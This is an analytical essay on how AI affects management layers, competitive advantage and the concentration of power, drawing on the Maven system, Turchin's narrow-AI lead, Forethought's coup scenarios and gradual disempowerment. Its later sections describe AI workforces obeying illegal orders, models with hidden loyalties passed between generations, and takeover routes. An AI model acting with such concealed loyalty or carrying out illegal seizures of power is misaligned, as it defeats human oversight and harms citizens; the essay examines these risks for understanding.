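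Farach assumes the values of f and doesn't measure them. The limit on how many people a manager can supervise also depends on each extra subordinate bringing more decisions. If a manager makes the same few decisions however large the team is, those decisions take up time but don't create that limit. If a team can cheaply try both options, computing can replace the manager's decision. In the model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026), AI flattens a company only if the company can remove a layer without raising its total cost, including the expected cost of mistakes.

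Companies seem to be getting flatter. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the management structures of more than 3,100 US public companies from the online résumés of 7 million employees. The companies had ten layers on average and flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI. This wasn't necessarily an improvement. In the same study, companies with more layers had better operating results but higher administrative costs, and flatter companies coped better with the Covid shock.

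More recent surveys show the same trend. About 41% of employees said their companies had cut management layers in 2025, according to figures from the consultancy Korn Ferry cited in Goldman (2026), *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*. Gallup found that the average US manager's team grew from 10.9 people in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. But average team size has risen 50% since 2013, according to HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026), so AI agents can't explain all of the growth. Two thirds of managers still led fewer than ten people. The average rose mainly because of very large teams (Allwork.Space, 2026).

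These figures aren't enough to locate the limit. If f were 0.02, the rise from 10.9 to 12.1 would mean that AI or something else had cut the reducible part by about 13%, but the same rise could occur if f were higher or zero. The 13% of managers who lead at least 25 people are evidence that f is at most 0.04 in their jobs only if they give each person enough attention, and a company can also reach a span of 25 by leaving staff to manage themselves.

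### Resistance and the loss of expertise

Redesigning an organisation deprives some people of work, money and standing, and they often resist it. The British navy, the best in the world at using battleships, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but first imagined its aircraft as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* uses this case to argue that adoption depends not only on cost but also on how much a technology disrupts an organisation's main task and the status of its elite.

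Maven met resistance of this kind when its leaders moved technology and money from intelligence analysis to artillery. Probasco reports that the move upset the intelligence community's plans and caused friction between the two groups. Some soldiers also doubted at first that AI would work for artillery. They changed their minds with experience, but soldiers also learned when to switch an algorithm off, so managers shouldn't assume that every objector is protecting a job. Managers can ask objectors which cases the software is likely to get wrong, then test it on those.

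Wider spans also leave less time for teaching. Fortune (2026) lists coaching and mentoring among the first things to suffer when a manager's team grows from six people to 12. A manager with six hours a week for coaching can give an hour to each of six people, but only about seven minutes to each of 50. AI could free more time for coaching, unless the company uses all the time saved to enlarge the team. In Farach's model, a company that treats coaching as overhead it can cut can widen its spans at once, and may not notice the loss of skill until it needs to promote someone.

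The loss may be greater if AI takes over the junior posts where people learn the work. Suppose the hospital group needs ten senior buyers and each stays for ten years, so it has to replace one a year. Training takes five years, and one trainee in four becomes a senior buyer. The group must therefore hire four trainees a year and keep 20 junior posts. If it cuts hiring to one trainee a year, nothing seems wrong for five years, because trainees hired earlier are still finishing. After that it gains only one senior buyer every four years, and ten years later it has two or three. The group might have replaced the others with AI, but it would have lost most of the people who could tell when the AI was making a bad purchase.

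Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the military to need better-educated junior staff, who can judge whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and weigh the political consequences of acting on it. AI could help train them by passing on the methods of experienced staff. But a novice who does well by following its suggestions may still be unable to recognise a bad one, and productivity figures don't measure that ability.

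An organisation can test trainees' judgement by having them decide some cases before they see the AI's answer, and by adding known errors to the proposals they review. For example, deciding ten orders a week, at 20 minutes each, would take a trainee a little over three hours. In a year of 50 working weeks, the trainee would make 500 decisions, which the organisation could compare with the AI's answers and with what happened afterwards.

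## When better information becomes a lasting advantage over rivals

An organisation that cleans up its records and retrains its staff will do better than its rivals for a while. If the hospital group can find spare stock in minutes and a competing group needs days, the faster group pays less for supplies and cancels fewer operations. This lead is temporary if the competitor can buy similar software and catch up in a year or two, but lasting if rivals know about it and try to close it for many years without success.

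A decisive strategic advantage requires more than a lasting lead, because its holder must be able to dominate all its rivals, even if they join forces or fight back. Walmart had a lasting lead over other American retailers from the early 1990s, but it couldn't stop Amazon from becoming a serious competitor.

### A decisive lead without superintelligence

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, an essay from about 2018, Turchin argues that a state could gain a decisive advantage with narrow AI, meaning systems that are good at particular tasks such as breaking codes or planning operations. Discussions of such an advantage often assume a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything. Turchin assumes that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence and that countries won't agree to stop trying. One power would then have to gain a decisive lead, take control of the world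 and watch every laboratory that might build a dangerous system. Turchin calls this plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and doesn't recommend it.

Turchin lists several routes to such a lead. AI might make a nuclear first strike credible by finding the enemy's weapons, disrupting its control systems or making missiles cheaper and deadlier. The threat alone might force the enemy to accept inspections. AI might also help to design new weapons, run drone swarms, manipulate public opinion or read all of an enemy's secrets. Another group of tools would help a large organisation think better by searching its records, combining its members' forecasts and finding hidden connections. He writes that such a system might look much like Palantir's, though he doesn't claim that Palantir's is meant for world domination.

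He thinks a state would need to combine several of these routes, and that the resulting advantage would last a year at most. He also concedes that most of the advantages he describes are "major", the researcher Kaj Sotala's term for advantages well short of decisive.

The state would also have to know that it was ahead. In the 1940s the United States had nuclear superiority, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the secret was out, and the Americans couldn't be sure how far behind the Soviets were. British codebreakers in the Second World War had better evidence of their lead, because Germany would have adopted harder codes if it had owned a machine like theirs, and it didn't adopt them. Turchin concludes that the lead has to begin with information about rivals, and that it is most likely to arise in the secret service of a nuclear superpower, which has money, data and weapons and can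 read published research without sharing its own.

Some of this is out of date. Turchin gives the US National Security Agency's budget as about $10 billion a year and expects secret agencies to outspend companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Governments now buy many of their best models from companies, as the US military did when it put Claude into Maven. A secret service can still combine a bought model with data that nobody else has, but its rivals may be able to buy a similar model.

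Turchin also adopts Alex Mennen's condition that AI would have to be better at taking over the world than at programming AI. Otherwise the leader would probably use it to build a stronger AI first, and the narrow route would no longer matter. So far programming ability has come first, since language models could write good software before they could run a shop at a profit.

The nuclear route is also very demanding. Suppose an enemy has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is only about 5%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker's chance of missing each launcher could be no more than about 1 in 2,850. The codebreakers' success also shows that a war can go on for years despite an information advantage, since the Allies read German messages for years and still had to fight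 until 1945.

### How much exclusive data is worth

A more ordinary lead might come from records that rivals can't get. How long it lasts depends on what the records are used for. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites the economist Joshua Gans's distinction between training data, which developers use to build a model, and input data, which the model works on afterwards. For the hospital group, ten years of past orders are training data for a model that forecasts demand, while the count of boxes in the basement is input data.

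Adding training data usually helps less as the dataset grows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which performance improves with data according to a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion. The exponent varies between tasks. If the error is proportional to n<sup>−0.3</sup>, where n is the number of records, ten times the data roughly halves the error (10<sup>−0.3</sup> ≈ 0.5).

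| Leader's records | Leader's error | Error of a rival with a tenth of the records | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.3 |

The rival always makes twice as many errors, but the gap in errors shrinks as both collect more records. To halve its error again, the leader would need 100 million records, and by then many of them would describe products that hospitals no longer use. A rival can sometimes make up for missing records with simulated ones, but free data are getting scarcer. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, which hurts newcomers more than companies that had already copied the pages.

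Input data don't follow this curve. A buyer can't learn from ten million old orders that 4,000 infusion lines are in a particular basement today. Exclusive access to current information, such as satellite images or a supplier's live stock levels, can therefore be worth more than a large archive, but only while the access lasts and the information is still accurate.

### When a small difference decides a contest

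Whether a shrinking information gap between rivals still matters depends on how much a small lead gains them. If one hospital group forecasts its needs with an error of 1.3% and another with 2.5%, the second wastes a little more stock but still treats its patients. But if both want the last 6,200 lines from the same supplier, the group that orders an hour earlier gets them all.

Repeated comparisons can also turn a slight edge into a near-certain win. In a ranking of AI models by users' preferences, Korinek and Vipra found OpenAI's best model 37 points ahead of Google's in November 2024. That gave it a 55.3% chance of producing the preferred answer to any one request. If users chose between the models afresh for each request, OpenAI would get about 55% of the work. If a ministry instead tried both models on 101 requests and gave the whole contract to the one that won more of them, OpenAI's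 chance of getting it would be about 86%, assuming the results were independent. With 1,001 requests, its chance would be above 99.9%.

In financial trading and some battles, a slight advantage in information can decide who wins. The loser may still recover, unless each win makes the next one easier.

### Computing, learning from use, speed and profits

Computing power is the easiest advantage to buy. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on it was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If two companies started with equal spending and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would spend 2.4 times as much as the other after three years and 4.2 times as much after five. If errors fell with computing power at the same rate as with data in the example above, the company spending more would then make about 35% fewer errors. But these growth rates can't last, because three more years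 of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending from about $40 billion a year to more than $2.5 trillion, roughly the size of Italy's economy.

Learning from use works when people notice and correct errors, as soldiers and developers did in the exercises that shaped Maven. A system with 100,000 users can collect more corrections than one with 1,000, but if it records every hurried click on "accept" as confirmation, it learns to repeat its own mistakes. Rivals can copy software more easily than the skills an organisation builds by using it, because those skills depend on the organisation's staff and procedures.

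Faster decisions give an organisation a lasting lead only if it uses its head start to get something that rivals can't easily take away. A hospital group that replans every day instead of every week can respond first to a shortage, but a rival group may copy the routine within months. If the faster group signs the only nearby supplier to a ten-year contract, it can keep an advantage even after its rival becomes just as fast.

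An organisation can sustain its lead over rivals by spending the resulting profits on widening it. Suppose better purchasing is worth $10 million a year to the hospital group. Reinvesting the money adds 20% to that lead each year, while imitation by rivals removes 40%. After five years the lead is worth $3.3 million a year. If imitation removes only 10%, the lead grows to $16.1 million a year. The outcome depends much more on the difference between these two rates than on the size of the original lead.

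### What figures on market concentration show

In American retailing, the leaders seem to have stayed ahead. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of US retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the top four firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. They note a link between heavy spending on information technology and growing sales, and cite research in which large software investments predicted later gains in market share.

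These correlations can't show how much of the growth came from better information. Large firms can spread the cost of software over more sales, so size may lead to software spending as well as result from it. Good managers may both buy better software and run better shops. Firms also grow by buying competitors. The share of private-equity buyouts that added a company to one the investors already owned rose from 43% in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

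National figures can mislead as well. Most of the rise in national retail concentration after 1990 came from chains expanding into new places. A chain that opens in a town with only one grocer increases its national share and gives the town's shoppers more choice. A rise in the combined share of the top four firms also doesn't mean that the same four stay on top. Sears was the largest American retailer in the 1970s and filed for bankruptcy in 2018.

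More recent evidence on AI suggests that the link between adoption and market concentration can change. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) uses job advertisements for AI skills as a sign that a firm is adopting AI. Across 88 industries between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more where the share of such advertisements rose by one standard deviation more. Between 2019 and 2025, the link almost disappeared.

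They attribute this to AI's fixed cost, which large firms can afford first. When AI gets cheaper, the firms already using it expand, but smaller firms also adopt it and win back customers. In their model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. They put US adoption at about 18%, so they expect concentration to fall.

The study is an incomplete draft, and adoption is too close to the estimated peak for much confidence that the US has passed it. Job advertisements also miss firms that only buy a chatbot subscription. After 2019, the study found, prices kept rising relative to costs in industries that adopted more AI, by about 4% for the same one-standard-deviation difference. Firms may therefore have more profit to reinvest even where the largest firm isn't gaining market share.

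### Concentration among the companies that supply AI

If thousands of organisations use AI from a few suppliers, the lasting advantage may belong to the suppliers. Korinek and Vipra explain why this market could become concentrated. Training a leading model costs a great deal up front, while each extra answer costs little. The same model can write software, plan holidays and check contracts, so its maker can spread the training cost over many industries. Companies that already own large amounts of data or many chips have a further advantage, and reasons to merge with model makers.

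At first, the market for AI models became more competitive. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Competition had pushed prices so low that they barely covered the cost of running the models.

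OpenAI nevertheless kept a large lead in users and revenue, so rivals can match a product without winning its customers. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, which had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to an estimate from early 2024. Many competing model makers can therefore all depend on one supplier.

Korinek and Vipra's figures are two years old, and the entry cost has risen steeply since. Anthropic's computing bill for 2023 was $433 million, about what it now spends every four days. A newcomer can still copy published methods, but it needs far richer investors than xAI did in 2023.

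### How quickly rivals catch up

Organisations that only want to use AI have a much easier time. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, a September report for Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) give the example of a test of PhD-level science in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question.

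At that rate, a bigger budget gives only a fairly short lead. A rival with a tenth of the leader's money would have to wait about 11 months to afford the same performance, and one with a hundredth about 22 months. Other estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one of only 3.2-fold a year on a mathematics test, which would lengthen the 11-month wait to about two years.

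The delay measures only how long rivals take to match the leader's past performance, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. It also leaves out private data and the time needed to retrain staff. A late adopter can rent the same model in an afternoon and still spend years changing who approves which decisions. This may be why some organisations keep their lead after the technology behind it has been replaced.

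Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, make catching up even easier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. An organisation that has downloaded such a model can keep using it even if the maker goes bankrupt or a foreign government objects. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than people think, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too. That matters for the suppliers' profits, but a hospital group gains from cheap AI either way, and it has more bargaining power if it can switch to an open model.

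### Poland buys Maven

Governments can also catch up by buying the leader's system. On 27 November 2026, after three years of tests and exercises, Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million for the Maven Smart System. All branches of its armed forces will use it, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. NATO had already bought its own version in only six months, and Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that nine member nations were using Maven by then.

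The purchase narrows the software gap between Poland and the United States, and probably widens Poland's lead over neighbours that can't buy Maven. It doesn't give Poland the same satellites, missiles or experience as the United States. Poland will also share any faults in the software with other users, so an enemy that learns to deceive one country's Maven may be able to deceive the others.

The deal also makes Poland depend on Palantir. Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, the defence minister, said the keys, servers and information would belong only to the Polish military. The ministry also says Palantir will have no access and no way to shut the system down remotely, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland's deal with Palantir* (2026). If these protections work, they deal with spying and sudden blackmail, but they don't oblige anyone to keep improving the software after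 the contract ends.

The longer Polish officers use Maven, the more it would cost to switch to another system. Suppose that after five years a competitor offers an equally good system for $300 million, but retraining staff and rebuilding data connections would cost another $120 million. Palantir could then charge almost $420 million and still be the cheaper choice. The US government might also gain influence over Poland, since it could restrict Palantir's exports. Polskie Radio reports a security specialist's warning that political changes can limit access to foreign systems.

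Wojciech Klicki of the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, warned that the deal would also weaken the prospects of European competitors. Kosiniak-Kamysz defended the choice, saying no other product on the world market offered the same capabilities. If he is right, Poland had little bargaining power even before it signed. Its cyber forces will keep developing two AI systems of their own, Airon and Nefryt, which could give Poland an alternative if they become good enough to take over some of Maven's work.

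Dependence can be stronger for physical goods such as chips than for software, because they can't be downloaded. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The same newsletter cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Control over an essential supply can slow a rival for years, but it also gives the rival a strong reason to smuggle, find substitutes or build its own factories.

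### What would make a lead decisive

Any of these leads could become decisive only if it grew faster than rivals could copy, buy or steal what produced it. Falling AI prices make such growth unlikely if the lead consists only of better software. It would be more likely if the leader's AI did most of the research on its successors and the leader kept the results secret, because each improvement could then speed up the next. The leader would still need enough chips and electricity to run the experiments.

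Whoever held the lead would also have to turn it into military or economic power. A state that knows where every enemy submarine is still needs weapons that can reach them, and a company that predicts demand perfectly still needs factories. Weapons and factories take time to build, and others can often see them being built. If Turchin is right that the advantage would last at most a year, most of the weapons would have to exist before the advantage began.

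For the advantage to last, rivals would have to be unable to respond. They could form an alliance, cut off supplies or threaten nuclear retaliation, and some of these responses work even for a side far behind in AI. A leader that controls something essential, such as the supply of advanced chips, could prevent some of these responses. If the leader is a company, a government can also break it up or take it over, unless the company has gained enough influence over the government to stop it.

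Finally, the leader would have to know all this and be willing to act on it, or at least credibly threaten to. In the evidence on retailers, AI suppliers and Maven, some leads lasted years and others came to depend on the leaders' systems, but no case met all these conditions. A leader could still believe it had met them. Turchin warns that a state that overestimates its lead could start a world war, and a rival that believes the same estimate might attack first.

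## How AI can concentrate power within an institution

Even a leader whose organisation is ahead of every rival needs staff to carry out orders. Staff can refuse, work slowly, talk to a journalist or resign, and a leader who expects this may never give the order. To hide how many operations were cancelled for lack of supplies, the head of a hospital group would also need help from schedulers, storekeepers and the people who compile the figures. An AI system could do most of that work without their help.

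### Refused orders in Seoul

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. He sent troops to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand an end to martial law. The troops' helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's permission to cross the airspace over Seoul. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that he refused three times because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. His refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes, which gave more lawmakers time to reach the building. At 01:02, they demanded an end to martial law.

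Other officers held back. One colonel, ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops not to cross the bridge that led there. The head of the special forces said he had defied a similar order because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). But he had sent troops to parliament and spoke only after the plan had failed, so he had reason to present himself well. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers ordered to seize the election commission's servers stalled on arrival, for example by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store.

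The resistance was only partial. Soldiers broke windows to enter the parliament building, and troops at the election commission took staff members' phones. But the Constitutional Court, in its ruling removing Yoon from office, found that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police", according to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). In July 2026 the country's highest court upheld a seven-year prison sentence in the first of his criminal cases to reach it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

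### Why the number of participants matters

If each participant in a plot has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one of N participants does so is 1 − 0.995<sup>N</sup>. That is about 10% for 20 people and almost 100% for 2,000. The US military's targeting cells had about 20 staff in exercises with Maven software and about 2,000 in the Iraq war. Those cells were doing lawful work, but the difference shows how far software can already shrink a staff.

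People watch their colleagues and superiors when deciding whether to refuse an order, so refusals aren't independent. In Seoul, all seven members of the counterintelligence command's legal office objected together to searching the election commission. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps advised that its orders were illegal, and the whole corps stayed in place while other units sent troops.

Fear or a convincing lie can also silence everyone at once. Suppose that half the time the leader seems certain to win and nobody speaks up, and that the rest of the time each person has a 1% chance of exposing the plot. The average chance per person is still 0.5%, but a large staff is much less of a safeguard:

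| Participants | Chance of exposure if decisions are independent | If everyone stays silent half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 63% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 99.996% | 50% |

If one of 2,000 copies of an AI model would carry out an illegal order, the others probably would too, so their number provides little protection. But a model that reliably refuses illegal orders would refuse them in every copy. Much therefore depends on who controls the model's training.

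Staff do not always use their power well. Officials sometimes obstruct the lawful policies of an elected government, and a large staff carried out Robodebt even though lawyers had warned that it needed a change in the law. A large workforce is most useful as a check when many people can see that an order is wrong and know that others see it too.

### How a small group could dispense with its staff

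Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and workers. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and weapons development, along with robots that can replace soldiers. AI was far from that level when the paper was published. From these assumptions, the paper derives three ways a few people could no longer need others' cooperation.

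The simplest way AI can concentrate power within an institution is through an AI workforce openly loyal to the institution's leader. Armies and ministries would adopt AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and competition, and somebody would have to decide whose orders it follows. Leaders have legitimate authority, so it would seem natural for the system to obey them. Forethought gives the example of military robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict, so that in some cases they would carry out an illegal order.

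Forethought expects close scrutiny of such systems but doubts that it would be enough. Leaders would push for obedient systems, and a war or other emergency could cut the checks short. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when, for example, a president and a court disagree about the law. If software had approved flights over Seoul, its designer would have had to decide years earlier whether a valid military order was sufficient. If the designer had decided that it was, the helicopters would have left at 22:46. If the software had also required a stated purpose, somebody could have entered a false one, and the software would have needed a way to check it.

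An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while serving one person's interests. Forethought judged that secretly giving a prominent system such a loyalty would have been very difficult in 2025. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The work also took many people, any of whom might have spoken up. If AI takes over the development of new AI, those people may no longer be involved. A hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation of systems to the next, and an army that inspected only the finished system might be too late to find it.

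The third way is through exclusive access, since a few executives or officials might have much stronger AI than the people who are supposed to check them. This could happen if one developer gets far ahead, although falling prices and open models make a long lead hard to keep. It could also happen inside a single AI company, where many employees now use the best models because they need them for research. If AI does the research and the company restricts dangerous abilities, only its leaders may still have full access.

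Open loyalty to one person, hidden loyalty and exclusive access to advanced AI each make the others easier to achieve. An AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person could build hidden loyalties into later systems, and auditors with weaker AI would have trouble finding them. A system with a hidden loyalty could also do its best work only for one person, which would give that person exclusive access to its full capabilities in practice.

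Someone plotting a coup could succeed without automating a whole army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces didn't intervene. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Machines that obey one commander would remove the need to persuade any of these soldiers.

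An elected leader could also concentrate power without robots, by replacing officials in bodies meant to limit his power, such as an electoral commission. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor rules strictly against opponents and leave supporters alone. These methods need far less advanced technology than a robot army, so this part of the forecast could come true soonest.

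### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that nobody plans. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. For example, autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education, and the paper argues that this was a major reason both countries became democracies about two generations later. If AI does the work that citizens used to do, governments have less reason to keep them healthy, educated and content.

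Their main comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers. If a government raised $80 billion a year from workers and their spending, and $20 billion from AI companies, a general strike that halted half of all human work for a year would cost the government about $40 billion. If it instead raised $20 billion from workers and $80 billion from AI companies, and the machines kept running, the same strike would cost it only $10 billion.

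A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make decisions faster, so even managers who value their staff feel pressure to replace them. A hospital storekeeper who knows where the infusion lines are kept loses her influence because the new system is cheaper, even if no one wants that to happen.

The outcome may look like good government for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption could fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. State payments to people who lose their jobs could add to the problem, because recipients depend on the government more than it depends on them.

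The oil comparison is inconclusive because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. Kulveit and colleagues also argue mostly from history and incentives, so they can't say how large a share of revenue or work AI would have to supply before governments behaved differently.

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* provides terms that help separate the two accounts. "Unitary leadership" means that AI displaces the generals, senior officials or board members a leader has relied on. "Human redundancy" means that ordinary people lose the bargaining power that came from their work, spending and military service. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry mainly about the first, and Kulveit and colleagues mainly about the second. If a president replaced his senior officials with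 AI while the economy still needed workers, a general strike could still force him out.

### Different warning signs

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex legislation has become. They would also track whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do. None of these measures would reveal a plot by five people. To detect one, an observer would have to look at who can give orders to the AI and who can see its records.

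| What to watch | If a small group is preparing to seize power | If people are gradually losing influence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over the AI | One person or office gains the final say | Formal authority stays the same, but officials rarely depart from the AI's advice |
| Access to the best systems | Leaders keep it while staff and auditors lose it | Many people may have it |
| Staff cuts | They fall early on lawyers, election officials and security staff | They come wherever AI is cheaper |
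| Records of AI use | They disappear or become secret | They exist, but few people can understand them |
| Public revenue | It need not change | More comes from AI profits and less from wages |

Some signs of concentrating power would be ambiguous. A ministry that dismisses half its lawyers may be saving money or removing people who object. It would help to know whether the remaining lawyers can still stop an order, and whether the minister has exempted his own use of AI from the rules for everyone else.

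The two dangers also call for different observers. A prosecutor can investigate a secret arrangement between an executive and a general, but gradual loss may involve no crime or secret to investigate, so a statistical office might notice it first.

### Rivals and suppliers with AI of their own

The coup argument is weakest if many institutions have similar AI. Courts, regional governments, opposition parties and competing companies could all use it, and most powerful people have a lot to lose if one group takes over. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, which ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, accepts that power might stay distributed by default. AI may improve too slowly for anyone to get far ahead, or existing institutions may respond in time. Leaders might also hesitate to use AI to seize power if they feared it would turn on them.

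Access to the same AI software doesn't give everyone the same authority, although Forethought agrees that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same abilities. A parliament with an excellent language model still has no soldiers, and a rival company can't countermand an order inside a ministry. In Seoul, the crucial period lasted less than three hours, far too short for a competitor to catch up.

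A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI supplier can act as a check on an institution's power. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from any business with it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court called the official record justifying these actions "slim". Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, and it expected the government to fight the ruling.

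The case supports both sides. A company could refuse, and a court protected it from punishment. But the punishment came within days and the ruling took almost six months, a delay that might have frightened a smaller supplier into agreeing. The government could also turn to a more willing company.

The government's position also has merit. An appeals court in Washington had earlier let the government go ahead with the designation. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche of the Justice Department, who welcomed that decision and said that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. If every army depended on a few suppliers, those suppliers' power to refuse would itself be a form of concentrated control.

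### Whether force still needs people

Police, soldiers and prison guards still do most of the work of repression, because software can't do physical tasks such as breaking down a door. Mechanics and drivers keep them supplied. Even Xinjiang's policing platform, which flagged people for officers to investigate, depended on a very large police force.

Iran provides stronger recent evidence. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the government had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. The cameras didn't stop millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

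But the same events show that a ruler doesn't always need the cooperation of his own people. Foreign fighters have fewer ties to the crowd, which may make them more willing to shoot, and robots would have no such ties. Better surveillance could also reduce the number of people a ruler needs to control protests, because arresting 50 organisers early may prevent a march of 50,000 people.

For now the objection holds. AI has greatly reduced the staff needed to choose targets but has done much less to replace the people who carry out arrests or occupy buildings. A general who could instantly locate every lawmaker in Seoul would still have needed people to detain them. That could change if armies deploy large numbers of autonomous weapons, so the spread of those weapons matters more to this argument than how well language models write.

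### What rulers don't hear

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may weaken autocrats by misinforming them. Democratic governments learn from elections, newspapers and protests when a policy is failing. An autocrat who silences critics loses that information, and a model trained on what remains will reproduce the official view. If software removes every complaint about a corrupt mayor, the central government may not learn of the corruption until there is a riot.

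China, for example, built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When Covid first appeared, officials in Wuhan didn't use the system, punished the doctor who raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until important local political meetings had ended.

Later experiments support part of the argument. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) describes simulations of AI censorship in which adding data from censored Chinese platforms hardly improved the model. Accuracy rose considerably when the model also learned from Chinese-language posts on Twitter, where people could speak more freely. An autocrat may therefore be able to use data from open societies to replace information he suppresses at home, at least about the language his critics use.

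Anastasopoulos and Lian add that even with better models, a stricter threshold for flagging people reduces false alarms but misses more opponents. As with benefit fraud, most of the people a surveillance system flags will be innocent, because real threats are rare. Citizens also change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for. In 2022, for example, Chinese protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no banned words.

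A leader's choice of staff can make his information worse. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous, so a dictator values loyalty above competence and makes more mistakes. AI might ease this trade-off, because a system could be both obedient and highly capable. It could also detect an outbreak directly from hospital records, even if local officials, such as those in Wuhan, were afraid to report it. But officials who knew the system was reading the records could alter them, and an obedient system might still act on its leader's mistaken assumptions.

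The best reply to this objection is that badly informed rulers can still be powerful. Distorted information makes them govern worse, often for years, and other people suffer most of the consequences. Moreover, a group seizing power needs good information for only a few days. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against the possibility of a perfectly controlled society than against the danger of a coup.

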